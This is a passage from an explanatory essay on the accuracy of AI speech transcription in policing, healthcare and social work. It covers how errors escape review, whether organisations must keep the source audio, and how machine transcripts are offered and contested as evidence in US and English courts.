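Priming can also occur with recordings that weren't made covertly. In an experiment at the University of York, participants looked for errors in a machine transcript and corrected them. One speaker had said "But yeah, no", which the software transcribed as "Yeah I know", turning a denial into an acknowledgement. Only 40% of the participants corrected it, according to Harrington. Priming may explain why the others didn't, but some of them may not have been paying attention.

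Errors that read smoothly are common. *Automatic transcription in policing contexts* (Harrington, Wormald and Buckley), an earlier analysis of the Bradford and Leicester recordings, reports an error rate of 10.3%. About 60% of the errors were wrong words, and 32.4% of those changed the meaning but still made sense in context, or roughly 20 in every 1,000 words transcribed. Nearly two thirds of these also sounded like what the speaker had said, so even a reviewer who listens while reading may miss them.

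How many errors reviewers catch depends heavily on who they are and how they work. In *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025) had 36 German speakers correct three-minute transcripts as the audio played, without replaying any of it. The participants reduced the error rate by about half.

In *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, a 2018 study of 217 clinical notes that doctors had dictated, professional medical transcriptionists cut the error rate in the software's drafts from 7.4% to 0.4%. The doctors then lowered it to 0.3% when they signed off on the notes. But 8.9% of the errors that the transcriptionists left were clinically significant, compared with 5.7% of those in the software's drafts. Dictation is probably easier to check than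 conversation, because one person is speaking and wants the software to get it right.

Missing speech may be harder to spot than wrong words, because the reviewer has to notice something that isn't there. *For the record*, a review of research on AI-generated clinical notes, identifies this as a particular difficulty with omissions.

Sometimes nobody checks a transcript against its recording. In the House of Lords Public Services Committee's *Police transcription* (2025), the linguist Kate Haworth describes a police force whose typists sent each interview transcript to an officer with a note asking the officer to check it. The officers did not check the transcripts, because the typists had signed a statement that the transcripts were accurate.

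### The arithmetic of spot checks

An organisation with thousands of transcripts might check a random sample of segments from each one. Suppose an hour-long transcript has 600 segments and 1.4% of them contain invented text, the rate Koenecke and colleagues found for Whisper in 2023. About eight segments would then contain inventions (600 × 0.014 = 8.4), though the rate can vary widely with the software and the recording.

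If the segments are independent of one another, each one that the checker picks has a 98.6% chance of being clean. The chance of finding at least one invention in n segments is:

Chance of finding at least one = 1 − 0.986ⁿ

Checking 30 segments gives a 34.5% chance, or about one in three. A 95% chance requires checking about 213 segments, more than a third of the recording.

A checker who finds no bad segments in a sample of 30 can be 95% confident only that the true rate of bad segments is below about 9.5%, which would still allow up to about 57 in the hour.

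These figures also assume that the checker recognises every invention they encounter. If checkers noticed only 40% of inventions, the same as the proportion of checkers who corrected "Yeah I know", the chance of catching one in a sample of 30 segments would fall to 15.5%. A 95% chance would then require checking 534 of the 600 segments.

In practice the segments are not independent. Inventions tend to occur in pauses and noise, so one transcript might have forty inventions and the next none. They may also cluster within a recording, so a checker who plays one three-minute stretch instead of 30 scattered segments could miss the whole cluster.

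Random samples are more useful for estimating how well a tool performs across many transcripts than for confirming that any one transcript is accurate. If a decision about Mr Hale depends on one line, someone should listen to the recording of that line and the conversation around it.

### Cheaper methods

Software can reduce the work by flagging passages worth playing back. The simplest method is to run the same recogniser again and look for differences, as Koenecke and colleagues did, but this misses any mistake the software makes every time, such as dropping the same "not". Barański and colleagues built a filter that deletes the stock phrases Whisper often produces when given noise. It lowered the word error rate, but such a filter risks also deleting a real "thank you".

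A recogniser from another company is a better comparison, because it will make some different mistakes. But both may still make some of the same ones, such as adding a "yeah" that nobody said or missing a stretch of overlapping speech.

Many recognisers give each word a confidence score, an estimate from 0 to 1 of how likely the word is to be right. Kuhn and colleagues tested the scores from nine systems on 90 English recordings, flagging every word below a certain score as a possible error. Even when they chose the best cut-off for each transcript in hindsight, about half of the flagged words were correct and about half of the errors went unflagged. Words the software left out had no score.

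Underlining the low-scoring words didn't help the 36 German speakers, who reduced the error rate by 48% with moderate underlining and by 47% with none. They were more likely to change the underlined words, so the underlining may have drawn their attention away from errors elsewhere.

A more promising method uses the numbers that the recogniser's decoder computes as it writes the transcript. Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026), in *From Text Metrics to Model Internals*, detected Whisper's hallucinations best by combining these numbers with an analysis of the text. Methods that used the text alone got worse without a correct transcript for comparison, which someone checking a real interview won't have. However, customers of a hosted transcription service usually can't see the decoder's numbers.

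Many transcription tools link the text to the audio, so users can click on a word to hear that moment. This makes checking much quicker, and Harrington recommends something similar for juries. However, users read the words before hearing them, which can prime what they hear, and they have nothing to click on where the software left speech out. Recognisers also make timing errors, as Harrington and colleagues found with theirs, so a link can lead to the wrong moment. Reviewers can limit the priming by hiding the text until they have played the passage and typed what they hear.

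## Whether the recording must be kept

Every method of checking a transcript requires the recording, and many organisations delete theirs within weeks. In most settings, no law requires them to keep it for a fixed period. A duty to keep the recording usually begins when a lawsuit is foreseeable or the police open an investigation. Until then, an organisation can generally delete audio on a routine schedule, and European data protection law may require it to.

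### Civil lawsuits

Spoliation is the loss or destruction of evidence that a party had a duty to preserve. In US federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs spoliation of electronic files, including audio.

The rule applies only if the party should have kept the file because a lawsuit was under way or foreseeable. At that point lawyers normally issue a litigation hold, an instruction to suspend routine deletion and keep anything relevant. The party must also have lost the file by failing to take reasonable steps to keep it, and the other side must have no way to restore or replace it. If the loss prejudices the other side, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice". Harsher measures, such as dismissing the case or telling the jury to presume that the recording was unfavourable, require a finding that the party intended to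 deprive the other side of the evidence.

The duty to preserve evidence can begin well before anyone sues. In *SA&H Alabama Holdings, LLC v. Last Minute Investments B Inc* (2026), a case in the US District Court for the District of Delaware, Jason Gerstman had sold his businesses and then deleted text messages to a former employee. He pointed out that he was not in litigation with the buyers when he deleted the messages in early 2024. But his messages from October 2023 showed that he thought the buyers might sue, so the court dated his duty from then. It found that he had acted in bad faith. It made no such finding about gaps in his call records, because the buyers had no evidence that he had suppressed anything.

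An organisation that deletes recordings on a fixed schedule before anyone has threatened to sue is usually safe from sanctions. Phil Favro, a US lawyer who advises on electronic evidence, describes two decisions from August 2025 in *Recent Cases Spotlight Retention Lessons for AI Content from Video Recordings*. Tuskegee University deleted Zoom recordings after 30 days and purged them after another 30. A man suing the university wanted the recording of a 2022 meeting he had attended, but it was purged months before the university learned of his lawsuit, and the court refused to impose sanctions. In the other case, CVS Health recorded Teams meetings only if a user chose to and deleted Teams messages after 90 days. It also avoided sanctions, because its duty to preserve evidence began at least two months after the material would have been deleted. Neither case involved an AI transcript, but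 the same reasoning would apply to the audio used to make one.

Courts have treated surveillance video in much the same way. In a discrimination case described in Reed Smith's *Routine video overwriting defeats spoliation claim*, the employer's duty to keep footage began when it received the employee's formal complaints to the federal and state agencies. The court accepted that the employer's cameras routinely recorded over old footage.

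A party that lost a recording may also escape sanctions if a copy could exist elsewhere. Mondaq summarises *Hubbard v. Crow*, in which the plaintiffs did not produce the unedited recording of a podcast. The court refused sanctions because the defendant had not shown that the recording was irreplaceable. Anyone disputing a transcript should therefore ask the software vendor and everyone else at the meeting for a copy. The transcript is a poor replacement for the recording when its accuracy is disputed.

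Prejudice should be easier to show. The Delaware court looked for "concrete suggestions" of what the lost evidence might have been, and a patient offers one by saying, "I told the doctor my brother drinks, not that I do."

Intent to deprive is harder to prove. Allman (2024), in *The Ubiquitous Role of the Specific "Intent to Deprive" Requirement*, explains that gross negligence is not enough. Deliberately deleting a file is not enough either, unless the party did it to keep the file from the other side. Judges infer the reason from circumstances such as timing and whether the party's explanation is believable. In one case Allman discusses, a company made no effort to save mobile phone data until at least seven months after a litigation hold, and the court could find no explanation but bad faith. In a New York case reported in *September's Notable Cases and Events in E-Discovery* (2024), a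 digest by the law firm Sidley, the defendant extended its hold to the relevant employees three days after losing their data. The court imposed sanctions but found the defendant's explanation credible, and so found no intent to deprive.

A judge can let the jury hear about the loss even if there was no intent. Allman mentions a case in which surveillance video was handled carelessly and the judge planned to allow evidence and argument about the failure to preserve it. A patient might likewise be able to tell a jury that the hospital had a recording of the appointment and did not keep it after receiving the complaint.

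A party can also be responsible for data that a vendor holds. Sidley's *Notable Cases and Events in E-Discovery* (2026) describes another New York case, in which the court sanctioned a plaintiff for failing to download its data in time from an outside service that it knew was closing. A hospital that learned of a dispute on day 20 and let its vendor delete the audio on day 30 would probably have to explain why it allowed the deletion.

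England and Wales have a similar starting point. Under the civil procedure rules on electronic disclosure, lawyers must warn their clients to preserve relevant documents, which include sound recordings, as soon as litigation is in prospect. This includes files that a retention policy would otherwise delete.

### Criminal cases

US defendants face a harder test when the police lose evidence. In *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988), the police had failed to refrigerate the clothing of a boy who had been sexually assaulted. Expert witnesses testified that tests on properly preserved samples might have cleared the defendant, Larry Youngblood. The US Supreme Court held that losing potentially useful evidence violates the constitutional right to due process only if the defendant can show that the police acted in bad faith. It found only negligence in this case.

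Bad faith depends on whether the police knew, when they lost the evidence, that it would help the defendant. This test is awkward for audio because officers who keep a machine transcript and delete the recording without playing it do not know that the recording contradicts the transcript. Not listening therefore makes a finding of bad faith less likely. A suspect is probably in a stronger position if he tells the officers before the deletion that he never said those words, because they then know why the recording matters.

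Justice Blackmun, dissenting, wrote that the Constitution requires "a fair trial, not merely a 'good faith' try at a fair trial". Justice Stevens agreed with the result but thought some losses could make a trial unfair even without bad faith. He was reassured in this case because the trial judge had told the jurors they could hold the lost evidence against the state, and none did. This suggested to him that the evidence would not have helped Youngblood. DNA tests on what was left of the evidence cleared Youngblood in 2000.

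Bernstein (1990), in *Fourteenth Amendment*, had already argued that earlier cases did not support the ruling. The ruling still sets the federal rule, but some states, including Tennessee, give defendants more protection under their own constitutions. The rule applies only to evidence that no longer exists. While a recording exists, US prosecutors must disclose it if it is favourable to the accused and material to the case, whether or not they have acted in good faith. A defence lawyer therefore has good reason to ask for the audio early.

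In England and Wales the police have a general duty to keep relevant material. The code of practice under the Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996 covers recordings of interviews with suspects and witnesses. If a prosecution follows, investigators must keep the material at least until the verdict. After a conviction they must keep it until the prisoner's release, or for six months if the court did not impose custody. Prosecutors must disclose anything that might reasonably undermine their case or help the defence. Legal Futures reports that the joint procedure of the police and the Crown Prosecution Service also stresses keeping the original audio when AI transcribes it.

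An English court can halt a prosecution if the police have lost a recording they should have kept and a fair trial is no longer possible. The defendant does not have to prove bad faith. The High Court set out this approach in *R (Ebrahim) v Feltham Magistrates' Court* (2001), which decided two cases. In one of them, officers had shown a driver a police video of his alleged speeding and later recorded over it. The court held that they should have kept it while he was still entitled to consider contesting the allegation.

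### Public records

Public bodies follow retention schedules, which list types of record and how long to keep each one. These schedules often treat a recording as a step towards the final document. General Records Schedule 5.2, which the US National Archives issues for federal agencies, has a category called intermediary records. It includes recordings an agency has fully transcribed and recordings it made to write detailed minutes. The agency may destroy them once the final record exists or when it no longer needs them for its business, whichever is later. The category excludes records the agency needs as evidence of how it made a decision. An official who relies on someone's exact words at a meeting may therefore have to keep the audio.

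Destroying the recording makes sense if the final document is accurate, but an error in it can last for decades. English councils must keep the case record of a child in care until the 75th anniversary of the child's birth. If a social worker's tool invents a line about a two-year-old and deletes the audio after 30 days, the line could stay in the file for 73 years, and nobody could check it against the recording after the first month.

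### Medical and social-work recordings

Hospitals keep a clinician's signed note for a period that varies by US state, but usually delete the recording behind it. UCLA Health keeps the audio and transcript for 14 days, and Microsoft stores those from Dragon Copilot, a popular AI scribe, for up to 90 days. Both figures come from a New York Times article reprinted in the Oman Observer, *Your doctor is using AI to take notes. What could go wrong?* (2026). UCSF Health deletes its recordings within 30 days. SimplePractice, which sells software to therapists, deletes the audio once it has produced a transcript. In Britain, some social-work tools delete audio after 30 days as standard, according to Ellen Lefley of JUSTICE.

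UCSF does not give patients a copy of the recording, even while it exists. It describes the recording as a temporary aid that falls outside the designated record set, the group of records that patients have a right to see and amend under HIPAA, the US health privacy law. *Compliance Considerations and Practical Guidance for Deploying AI Scribes in Healthcare*, from the law firm Thompson Coburn, advises providers to state in their policies whether audio and draft transcripts belong to the set. UCSF's position is open to argument because the set includes records that a provider uses to make decisions about a patient, and a recording that a doctor replays before choosing a treatment might well qualify.

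UCSF also generally bars patients from recording appointments on their own devices. But one of its doctors, Michael Turken, told the Times that patients can always ask, and that recording is already common in fields such as cancer care.

### A note first read on day 45

Suppose Ms Carr visits Mr Hale on day 0. On day 2 she approves an AI-generated note that includes the line "Mr Hale has given up since his mother's death." The tool deletes the audio on day 30. On day 45 Mr Hale reads his file before a meeting about his care and objects that he had only given up an allotment.

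Ms Carr may have made dozens of visits since and may not remember the allotment. Joan can support her brother, but the council might suspect that she is doing so out of loyalty. The council can settle the matter if it has kept the transcript, because in this case the mistake was in the summary.

Asking for the file earlier might not save the audio. Under the UK General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the council normally has a month to answer a request for personal data. If Mr Hale asked on day 10, the council could reply on day 40 and still be on time. Section 173 of the Data Protection Act 2018 makes it a criminal offence to destroy data to prevent its disclosure, but the council has a defence if the deletion would have happened anyway.

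The result would differ with other retention periods. This table assumes that each organisation uses all the time it allows itself:

| Organisation or tool | Audio deleted | Position on day 45 |
|---|---|---|
| SimplePractice | Once transcribed | Gone since about day 0 |
| UCLA Health | Day 14 | Gone for 31 days |
| UCSF Health | Day 30 | Gone for 15 days |
| Some UK social-work tools | Day 30 | Gone for 15 days |
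| Microsoft Dragon Copilot | Day 90 | 45 days left |
| Newcastle City Council's vendor | Day 120 | 75 days left |

Even the longer retention periods start with the conversation, but Mr Hale can't object until he has read the note. If he had first seen it on day 130, the audio would already have been deleted in every case. A lawsuit would not help much either. A US court, for example, would probably find that nobody had a duty to preserve the recording on day 30, because nobody knew there was a dispute.

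### The case for deletion

A recording contains much more than the note. Doctors have always left asides and off-the-record remarks out of the file, but a microphone picks them up. It also picks up details about relatives and friends who never agreed to a recording, as *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* points out. In Mr Hale's case, the council would store Joan's voice and her opinion of her brother. Some patients already hold back when they know a doctor is recording them, and they might hold back more if the hospital kept the audio for years.

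Under the GDPR, which has near-identical EU and UK versions, organisations may collect only the personal data they need for a stated purpose (data minimisation) and may not keep it in identifiable form for longer than that purpose requires (storage limitation). Misrai, Bruchon and colleagues write in *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations* (2026) that recordings of consultations will ordinarily count as health data, which has extra protection. If a hospital records a visit only to write a note, it has no further reason to keep the audio once the doctor has approved the note.

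This argument is strong, but it depends on how the organisation defines its purpose for recording. The GDPR does not set a number of days for keeping recordings. A council that records visits partly so that people can challenge the notes has a reason to keep the audio until they have had the chance to do so, provided it tells them this at the start.

Deleting the recording also protects people, because hackers cannot steal it and employees cannot browse through it once it is gone. Physicians Practice (2026) reports that after each visit a vendor holds the audio, an interim transcript, a draft note and data about the visit and the patient.

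Storage costs very little. Speech compressed to 32 kilobits per second takes up 14.4 megabytes an hour, so the 6,000 hours a year that Newcastle's project allows for would fit into about 86 gigabytes, less than many phones can hold. The larger expense is having staff secure the recordings, remove other people's details from them and search them for a lawsuit. Favro warns that stockpiled meeting transcripts and summaries could significantly increase the cost of legal review, and argues that organisations should not keep inaccurate transcripts for years. That is a good reason to delete the text, but hospitals and councils tend to keep the text and delete the audio it was written from.

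The most controversial reason for destroying these records is the risk of malpractice suits. A full transcript can differ from the signed note, and a patient's lawyer may be able to obtain it. James Flynn, a lawyer at Epstein Becker Green, argues that a clean clinical note is the best foundation for decisions and that "excess AI artifacts muddy that narrative." A doctor looking for an allergy should not have to read through confidence scores and rejected drafts, but a hospital can keep such material out of the clinical note without destroying it. Flynn's colleague Alaap Shah recommends a separate repository for records of how the AI system performed.

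Fear of lawsuits is also a weaker reason than privacy, because it protects the hospital, possibly at the patient's expense. It may not even protect the hospital. Misrai and colleagues note that a transcript can help a clinician whose reasoning followed the guidelines. A recording would also help a doctor who warned a patient about a side effect but forgot to write it down.

### The case for keeping it

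JUSTICE's argument is about a parent who tells a family court "I didn't say that" after the audio has been deleted. Lefley calls the deletion "potentially a fatal flaw" in the safeguards because it undermines the court's job of letting people challenge evidence fairly and correct mistakes.

A recording matters more when software writes the note than when a social worker does. Family courts have always relied on social workers' notes, mostly of unrecorded conversations, and a judge could still hear from both sides as before. But a social worker who writes her own note has heard the words and chosen to put them down. With an AI-generated note, software chose the words, and the social worker may only have skimmed them. If she cannot remember the remark, she can say little more than that she approved the text. This loss of evidence is also easier to avoid than it used to be, because the council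 had a recording and destroyed it.

Katherine Goodman and Daniel Morgan made a different argument in "Digital Exhaust or Digital Gold?", a December 2025 article in the New England Journal of Medicine. According to IPCSG's *AI Medical Scribes*, a summary on a blog for prostate cancer patients, they believe that most and perhaps all US health institutions delete transcripts after the doctor finalises the note, mainly for fear of malpractice claims. Transcripts are therefore kept long enough for editing but usually not long enough for a patient to find a lawyer. Their evidence is mostly conversations with colleagues, since institutions have not made their policies public. The retention periods at UCLA and UCSF fit this pattern, though those systems do not necessarily delete anything the moment the doctor signs.

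Goodman and Morgan mainly want to keep transcripts for research. Without them, hospitals cannot measure how often AI-generated notes are wrong or how often doctors catch the mistakes. Goodman and Morgan describe a hypothetical patient whose back pain feels "like fire across the side." The area hurts to touch, but movement does not make the pain worse. The AI-generated note calls it musculoskeletal pain and plans physical therapy. The patient's own words suggest other possibilities, including shingles without a rash, but a doctor reading the note later would not see those words. *Med Op-Ed*, a digest of medical commentary, also quotes them asking whether people with rare cancers mention subtle symptoms years before their diagnosis.

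*The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* also raises a concern about fairness, because doctors can more easily ignore or play down a patient's account if the patient's own words are not on file. The paper accepts that hospitals must weigh this against storage limitation, security and legal exposure.

These arguments require different kinds of records. Researchers can often use transcripts without names, and Goodman and Morgan suggest removing the names permanently to reduce the legal risk. A parent in a family court needs the recording of one particular conversation, with everyone in it identified.

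### False denials

Deleting audio also helps people who did say something and now wish they hadn't. Lefley warns that parents could gain by falsely claiming a record is inaccurate, knowing that no recording can contradict them. Researchers call this benefit the liar's dividend.

Discarding recordings may do the most harm to people who truthfully deny a statement. Suppose a court's files contain 1,000 damaging statements, 20 of which the supposed speaker never made. While the recordings exist, only those 20 people object, because a recording would expose a false denial. Once the audio is gone, 10% of the other 980 also deny what they said. The court now hears 118 denials, only 20 of which (about 17%) are true. A judge who has seen many false denials may become sceptical of all of them.

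I made up these numbers, and Lefley does not point to a real case of a parent lying in this way. People also made false denials about handwritten notes. But the incentive to lie is clear, and a council that keeps the audio protects its social workers from false accusations and parents from false notes.

### What organisations could do instead

The most direct solution is to keep the audio until the person has had time to read the note and object:

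Deletion day = day the person receives the note + days allowed for objections

If Mr Hale receives the note on day 45 and has 30 days to object, the council can delete the audio on day 75. If it sends him the note on day 2, it can delete the audio on day 32, only two days later than the tool deletes it now. Sending notes promptly therefore achieves most of the benefit without keeping recordings much longer. Hospitals that already post notes online, as UCSF does, could do this fairly easily.

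Some people will not read the note, and others will need help to understand it. In cases of domestic abuse, sending it to the home could be dangerous. Councils would need exceptions, and probably a longer period for people who cannot respond quickly.

Misrai and colleagues also favour keeping the recording for a short time with restricted access, but under their proposal it could be deleted as soon as the clinician has validated the transcript, or after a brief period of quality checks. This lets the clinician check the transcript against the audio, but the patient may not have seen the note before the recording is deleted.

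A hold on dispute is cheaper, because the organisation keeps only the recordings that someone has challenged. Article 18 of the GDPR already lets people require an organisation to keep data they need for a legal claim, even when the organisation has no further use for it. Staff must be able to stop the vendor's automatic deletion, so it is worth checking that they can before signing the contract. A hold would not have helped Mr Hale, who did not know about the mistake until day 45.

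Restricted access makes longer retention less intrusive. A council could let only a records officer open the audio and log each time they do. This would stop managers from casually listening to staff or clients, but a court could still order disclosure and a determined hacker might still get in.

An organisation that keeps the raw transcript can find errors that the language model made when summarising, but not words that the recogniser misheard or attributed to the wrong person. How the organisation stores the transcript also matters. Since 17 June 2026, SimplePractice has kept transcripts for customers who opt in, but it removes identifying details and the link to the client's file, so a client who disputes a note cannot use the transcript to check what she said. Misrai and colleagues propose pseudonymised transcripts, which replace names with codes but still let someone who holds the key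 find the right conversation.

Organisations can also store a file fingerprint, the kind of checksum that forensic transcribers use to show that nobody has altered a recording. The fingerprint is too short for anyone to reconstruct any of the sound from it. If the council deletes the audio and a copy later turns up in the vendor's backup, a matching fingerprint would show that it is the same file. It would not help with a recording Joan had made on her own phone, because a separate recording of the same conversation has a different fingerprint. A fingerprint costs almost nothing, but it is useful only if a copy of the file survives. If no copy survives, the parties have to prove what was said by other means, under the rules of evidence.

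Another option is to give the person a copy of the audio. Some parents already record their meetings with social workers. Community Care's *Parents increasingly making covert recordings of social workers for court* reports guidance from the Family Justice Council, an advisory body for England and Wales, which warns that the data protection exemption for purely domestic activities does not cover these recordings. An official copy would also raise privacy problems, particularly when other people are speaking on it, but a parent who was offered one would have less reason to record in secret.

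## Offering and contesting a machine transcript in court

On 1 August 2025, two police detectives in Taylor, Michigan, interviewed a man named Smith, whom they had arrested the day before. They handed him a printed list of his Miranda rights, including the right to have a lawyer present during questioning, and he initialled each one. In an AI-generated transcript of the interview, Smith says, "But I need to have an attorney here," but in the recording he asks, "Do I need to have an attorney here?"

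The software got one word in eight wrong and missed a question mark. In US law, errors like these can decide whether prosecutors may use a confession. Once a suspect in custody asks for a lawyer, the police must stop questioning him until he has one, unless he restarts the conversation. But the request must be clear, and in *Davis v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that "Maybe I should talk to a lawyer" was too vague to count. Asking whether one needs a lawyer is even vaguer, whereas "I need to have an attorney here" sounds like a request.

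In *U.S. v. Smith*, Smith asked the federal court for the Eastern District of Michigan to suppress his answers, which would have kept prosecutors from using them to prove their case. Judge Terrence Berg refused on 15 June 2026. According to eDiscovery Today, a blog on electronic evidence, Berg listened to the recording, corrected the transcript in a footnote and found that Smith had never unambiguously asked for a lawyer. Patrice objects less to the software than to the legal test, which ordinary suspects find very hard to meet.

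No court reporter had reviewed the transcript. The government had supplied it for convenience, and Berg treated it as a reading aid, so the recording took precedence over it.

An error in the other direction would be harder to catch. If a suspect says "But I need to have an attorney here" and the software writes "Do I need to", a defence lawyer who reads only the transcript may see nothing worth raising. Defence lawyers therefore have to play the recording, even when the transcript looks unhelpful to their client.

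Berg would have had a harder decision if the police had deleted the audio. Prosecutors must show that a suspect probably waived his rights, and without the recording they would have had to rely on the detectives' memory to contradict a transcript that the government itself had handed over.

*Smith* does not settle whether a jury may treat a machine transcript as evidence, because a judge deciding whether to suppress a statement may consider material that would be inadmissible at trial, unless it is privileged. Rulings on the trial question seem scarce. The recent decisions in Texas, Virginia and Nova Scotia concerned transcripts of depositions and court proceedings, which have their own rules. A closer comparison may be *State v. Puloka* (2024), in which a Washington state judge excluded phone footage that AI software had enhanced. The software had added detail that the camera never captured,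 much as a speech recogniser can fill a pause with words.

### Relevance and authentication

Suppose Ms Ortiz sues her employer for discrimination in a US federal court. At a disciplinary meeting she said, "I didn't miss the deadline." The company's software transcribed this as "I did miss the deadline", and the company wants the jury to read that line. Her lawyer can object on several grounds but must state each one specifically, because an appeal court will usually ignore a ground that nobody raised at trial.

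To be admitted, the line must first be relevant, meaning that it makes a fact that matters to the case more or less likely. It is relevant here only if Ms Ortiz said it. Under Rule 104(b) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could find that she did, not whether she actually did. A transcript of a meeting she attended will normally be enough. In May 2026 the federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules recommended rewriting Rule 104(b) because it has confused some courts. The new wording, set out in the *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), still depends on what a jury could reasonably find, so it would probably not help her.

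Rule 403 is more promising because it lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if the risk of misleading the jury or causing unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value. Ms Ortiz's lawyer should raise this before trial, with a sworn statement from her. The statement should identify the disputed line and give the words she remembers, because a judge can more easily dismiss a general complaint that AI makes mistakes.

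The company must then authenticate the transcript, which again takes only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what the company claims. A colleague who was in the room could testify that the words are Ms Ortiz's, or someone who knows her voice could identify it on the recording. An IT manager's testimony about the software will not show that the words are hers.

Rule 901(b)(9) also lets the company authenticate the transcript by describing a process or system and showing that it produces an accurate result. Since 2017, Rule 902(13) has let a qualified person certify this in writing instead of testifying. The company must give Ms Ortiz reasonable notice and let her inspect the record and the certificate, so she has a chance to challenge them.

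Her lawyer should ask what kind of audio the accuracy figure comes from. An error rate of 3% on clear recordings is a poor guide to how the software handles six people around one laptop. The lawyer should also ask for the source audio, the software version and settings, any list of keywords the company supplied, the raw output and a history of edits. If the audio exists, someone can run it through the same software again. A second transcript with "didn't" in it would be useful evidence against the first, although a matching one would prove little.

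The other side can still object that the information is unreliable even when the transcript comes with a certificate, according to the committee note to Rule 902(13). In practice, judges leave many disputes about authenticity to the jury. Furman's report mentions a federal case in Virginia in which a witness's testimony was enough to authenticate a video, despite a credible claim that it was a deepfake. If the company's HR manager testifies that the transcript matches what she heard, the judge will probably let it past the authentication stage. Ms Ortiz's lawyer can then ask the manager whether she remembered the sentence before she read it.

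### The original recording

Rule 1002 requires a party to produce the original recording to prove its contents. While the audio exists, this is Ms Ortiz's best objection to a transcript offered on its own. Rule 1003 usually allows a duplicate instead, and the company might argue that a transcript is one, because the definition of a duplicate includes a counterpart made by an electronic process. But the process must accurately reproduce the original. Text does not reproduce a voice, and the parties dispute the text's accuracy.

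The rule does not stop people from testifying about the conversation itself. The HR manager may tell the jury from memory what Ms Ortiz said, even if the company has a perfect recording. The rule also does not help much when software transcribes live speech without saving the audio, because there was never a recording.

Rule 1004 makes an exception when all the originals are lost or destroyed, unless the party offering the other evidence lost or destroyed them in bad faith. A company that deleted the audio on a routine 30-day schedule would probably qualify. The exception therefore makes it easier to use a transcript when nobody can check it against the audio. Ms Ortiz's lawyer should make the company account for every copy before accepting that the recording is gone. Sanctions for losing the recording have separate, stricter conditions.

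She can still contest the transcript after the judge admits it. Under Rule 1008, the jury decides whether other evidence of a lost recording accurately reflects what was on it. Her lawyer could call her colleagues or an expert on the mistakes this type of software makes.

Ms Ortiz also needs to be careful in her deposition. Rule 1007 lets the company prove the content of the recording through her testimony or a written statement from her. If a lawyer shows her 40 pages and she agrees that they look right, she may have supplied the proof the company lacked. It would be safer for her to say that she cannot confirm the wording without hearing the audio.

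### Two hearsay questions

A transcript raises one hearsay question about the speaker and another about whoever, or whatever, wrote the words down.

Ms Ortiz's supposed admission easily gets past the hearsay rule. Under Rule 801(d)(2), a party's own statement is not hearsay when the other side offers it against that party. The reasoning is that she cannot reasonably object to being unable to cross-examine herself. But this assumes that she made the statement, so the hearsay rule gives her little protection against an admission she never made.

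The hearsay rule restricts other speakers' statements more. If the company offers a colleague's remark that Ms Ortiz was always late, to prove that she was, the remark is hearsay and needs an exception. If the software puts that remark under her name, an inadmissible accusation can look like an admissible confession, so her lawyer should ask the judge to decide who was speaking before the jury sees the transcript. To decide whether the hearsay rule allows a statement, a judge generally needs to find the necessary facts more likely than not, which is a higher standard than for authentication.

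The second question is whether the software's rendering of the speech is hearsay. Under federal law, only a person's statement can be hearsay, and software is not a person. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), the federal appeals court for the western states held that a map pin and coordinates that Google Earth had generated automatically were not hearsay. Furman reports that the advisory committee also thinks the hearsay rule probably does not apply to AI output, because nobody can cross-examine a program.

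Human review can add a hearsay problem that raw machine text does not have. If the HR manager listened to the meeting and corrected the draft, the transcript partly reflects her account of what she heard. The company may then need a hearsay exception for her account, such as the one for records that a business makes as a regular practice. A transcript made specially for the lawsuit is unlikely to qualify for that exception. The company can usually solve the problem by calling her as a witness.

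If the reviewer no longer remembers the meeting, the company might use the exception for recorded recollections. She would have to testify that she made or adopted the transcript while her memory was fresh and that it accurately reflected what she knew. A manager who clicked "approve" without reading it could not truthfully say that. If the exception applies, the company may have the transcript read aloud to the jury, but only Ms Ortiz may offer it as an exhibit.

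Criminal defendants have a constitutional right to confront the witnesses against them. Appeals courts have generally not treated raw machine output as a witness's statement, but an employee who decided that a disputed word was "did" made a choice that the defence can question. The defence should find out who edited the transcript and object if prosecutors rely on that person's choices without calling them to testify. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Supreme Court barred an expert from presenting an absent analyst's findings to the jury to support the expert's own opinion. Lower courts disagree about whether experts may still rely on such findings without disclosing them. An audio expert who works from a colleague's transcript could face the same objection.

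### Completeness, reading aids and instructions

An accurate transcript can still mislead if a party quotes it selectively. Suppose the company quotes Ms Ortiz saying, "I was late with it," and stops before "because you sent it to me on Friday." Under Rule 106, she can insist that the jury hear the rest at the same time if fairness requires it. Since December 2023, she can do this even if the rest is hearsay, and the rule also covers unrecorded speech. If the software dropped the second half of the sentence, a witness who heard it may be able to testify to it.

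The parties will often agree to play the recording and let jurors read along in the transcript. Courts have long allowed this. Since December 2024, Rule 107 has set conditions for illustrative aids, which help a jury understand evidence but are not evidence themselves. A judge may forbid an aid if the risk that it will mislead substantially outweighs its usefulness. The jury cannot take the aid into the jury room unless every party consents or the judge finds good cause.

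Courts sometimes admit a transcript as an exhibit alongside the recording and sometimes allow it only as a listening aid, so a lawyer should find out early which use the other side intends. If the transcript is only an aid, the company has no good reason to send it to the jury room, where jurors could reread the false admission without replaying the audio.

The federal appeals court that covers Michigan set out an order of preference for transcripts in *United States v. Robinson* (1983). Ideally, the parties agree on one. Otherwise, the person who made the transcript should verify it, and the judge should compare it with the recording before the jury sees it. Giving the jury two rival versions is the least desirable choice. A machine transcript has no human transcriber to verify it, so someone has to listen to the whole recording first. The judge's comparison also becomes more important.

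Ms Ortiz's lawyer can ask the judge to have the disputed passage played without any text, or to have the line replaced with "[disputed]". Either option is better than correcting the line afterwards, because a correction would not fully undo the priming.

Her lawyer should also request a limiting instruction. Judges commonly tell jurors that the recording is the evidence and that they should rely on what they hear if the transcript differs. Jurors can't do that if the recording no longer exists. The judge could instead tell them that software produced the transcript, that such software can invent words or assign them to the wrong person, and that nobody can now compare the transcript with the speech.

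### Proposed Rule 707

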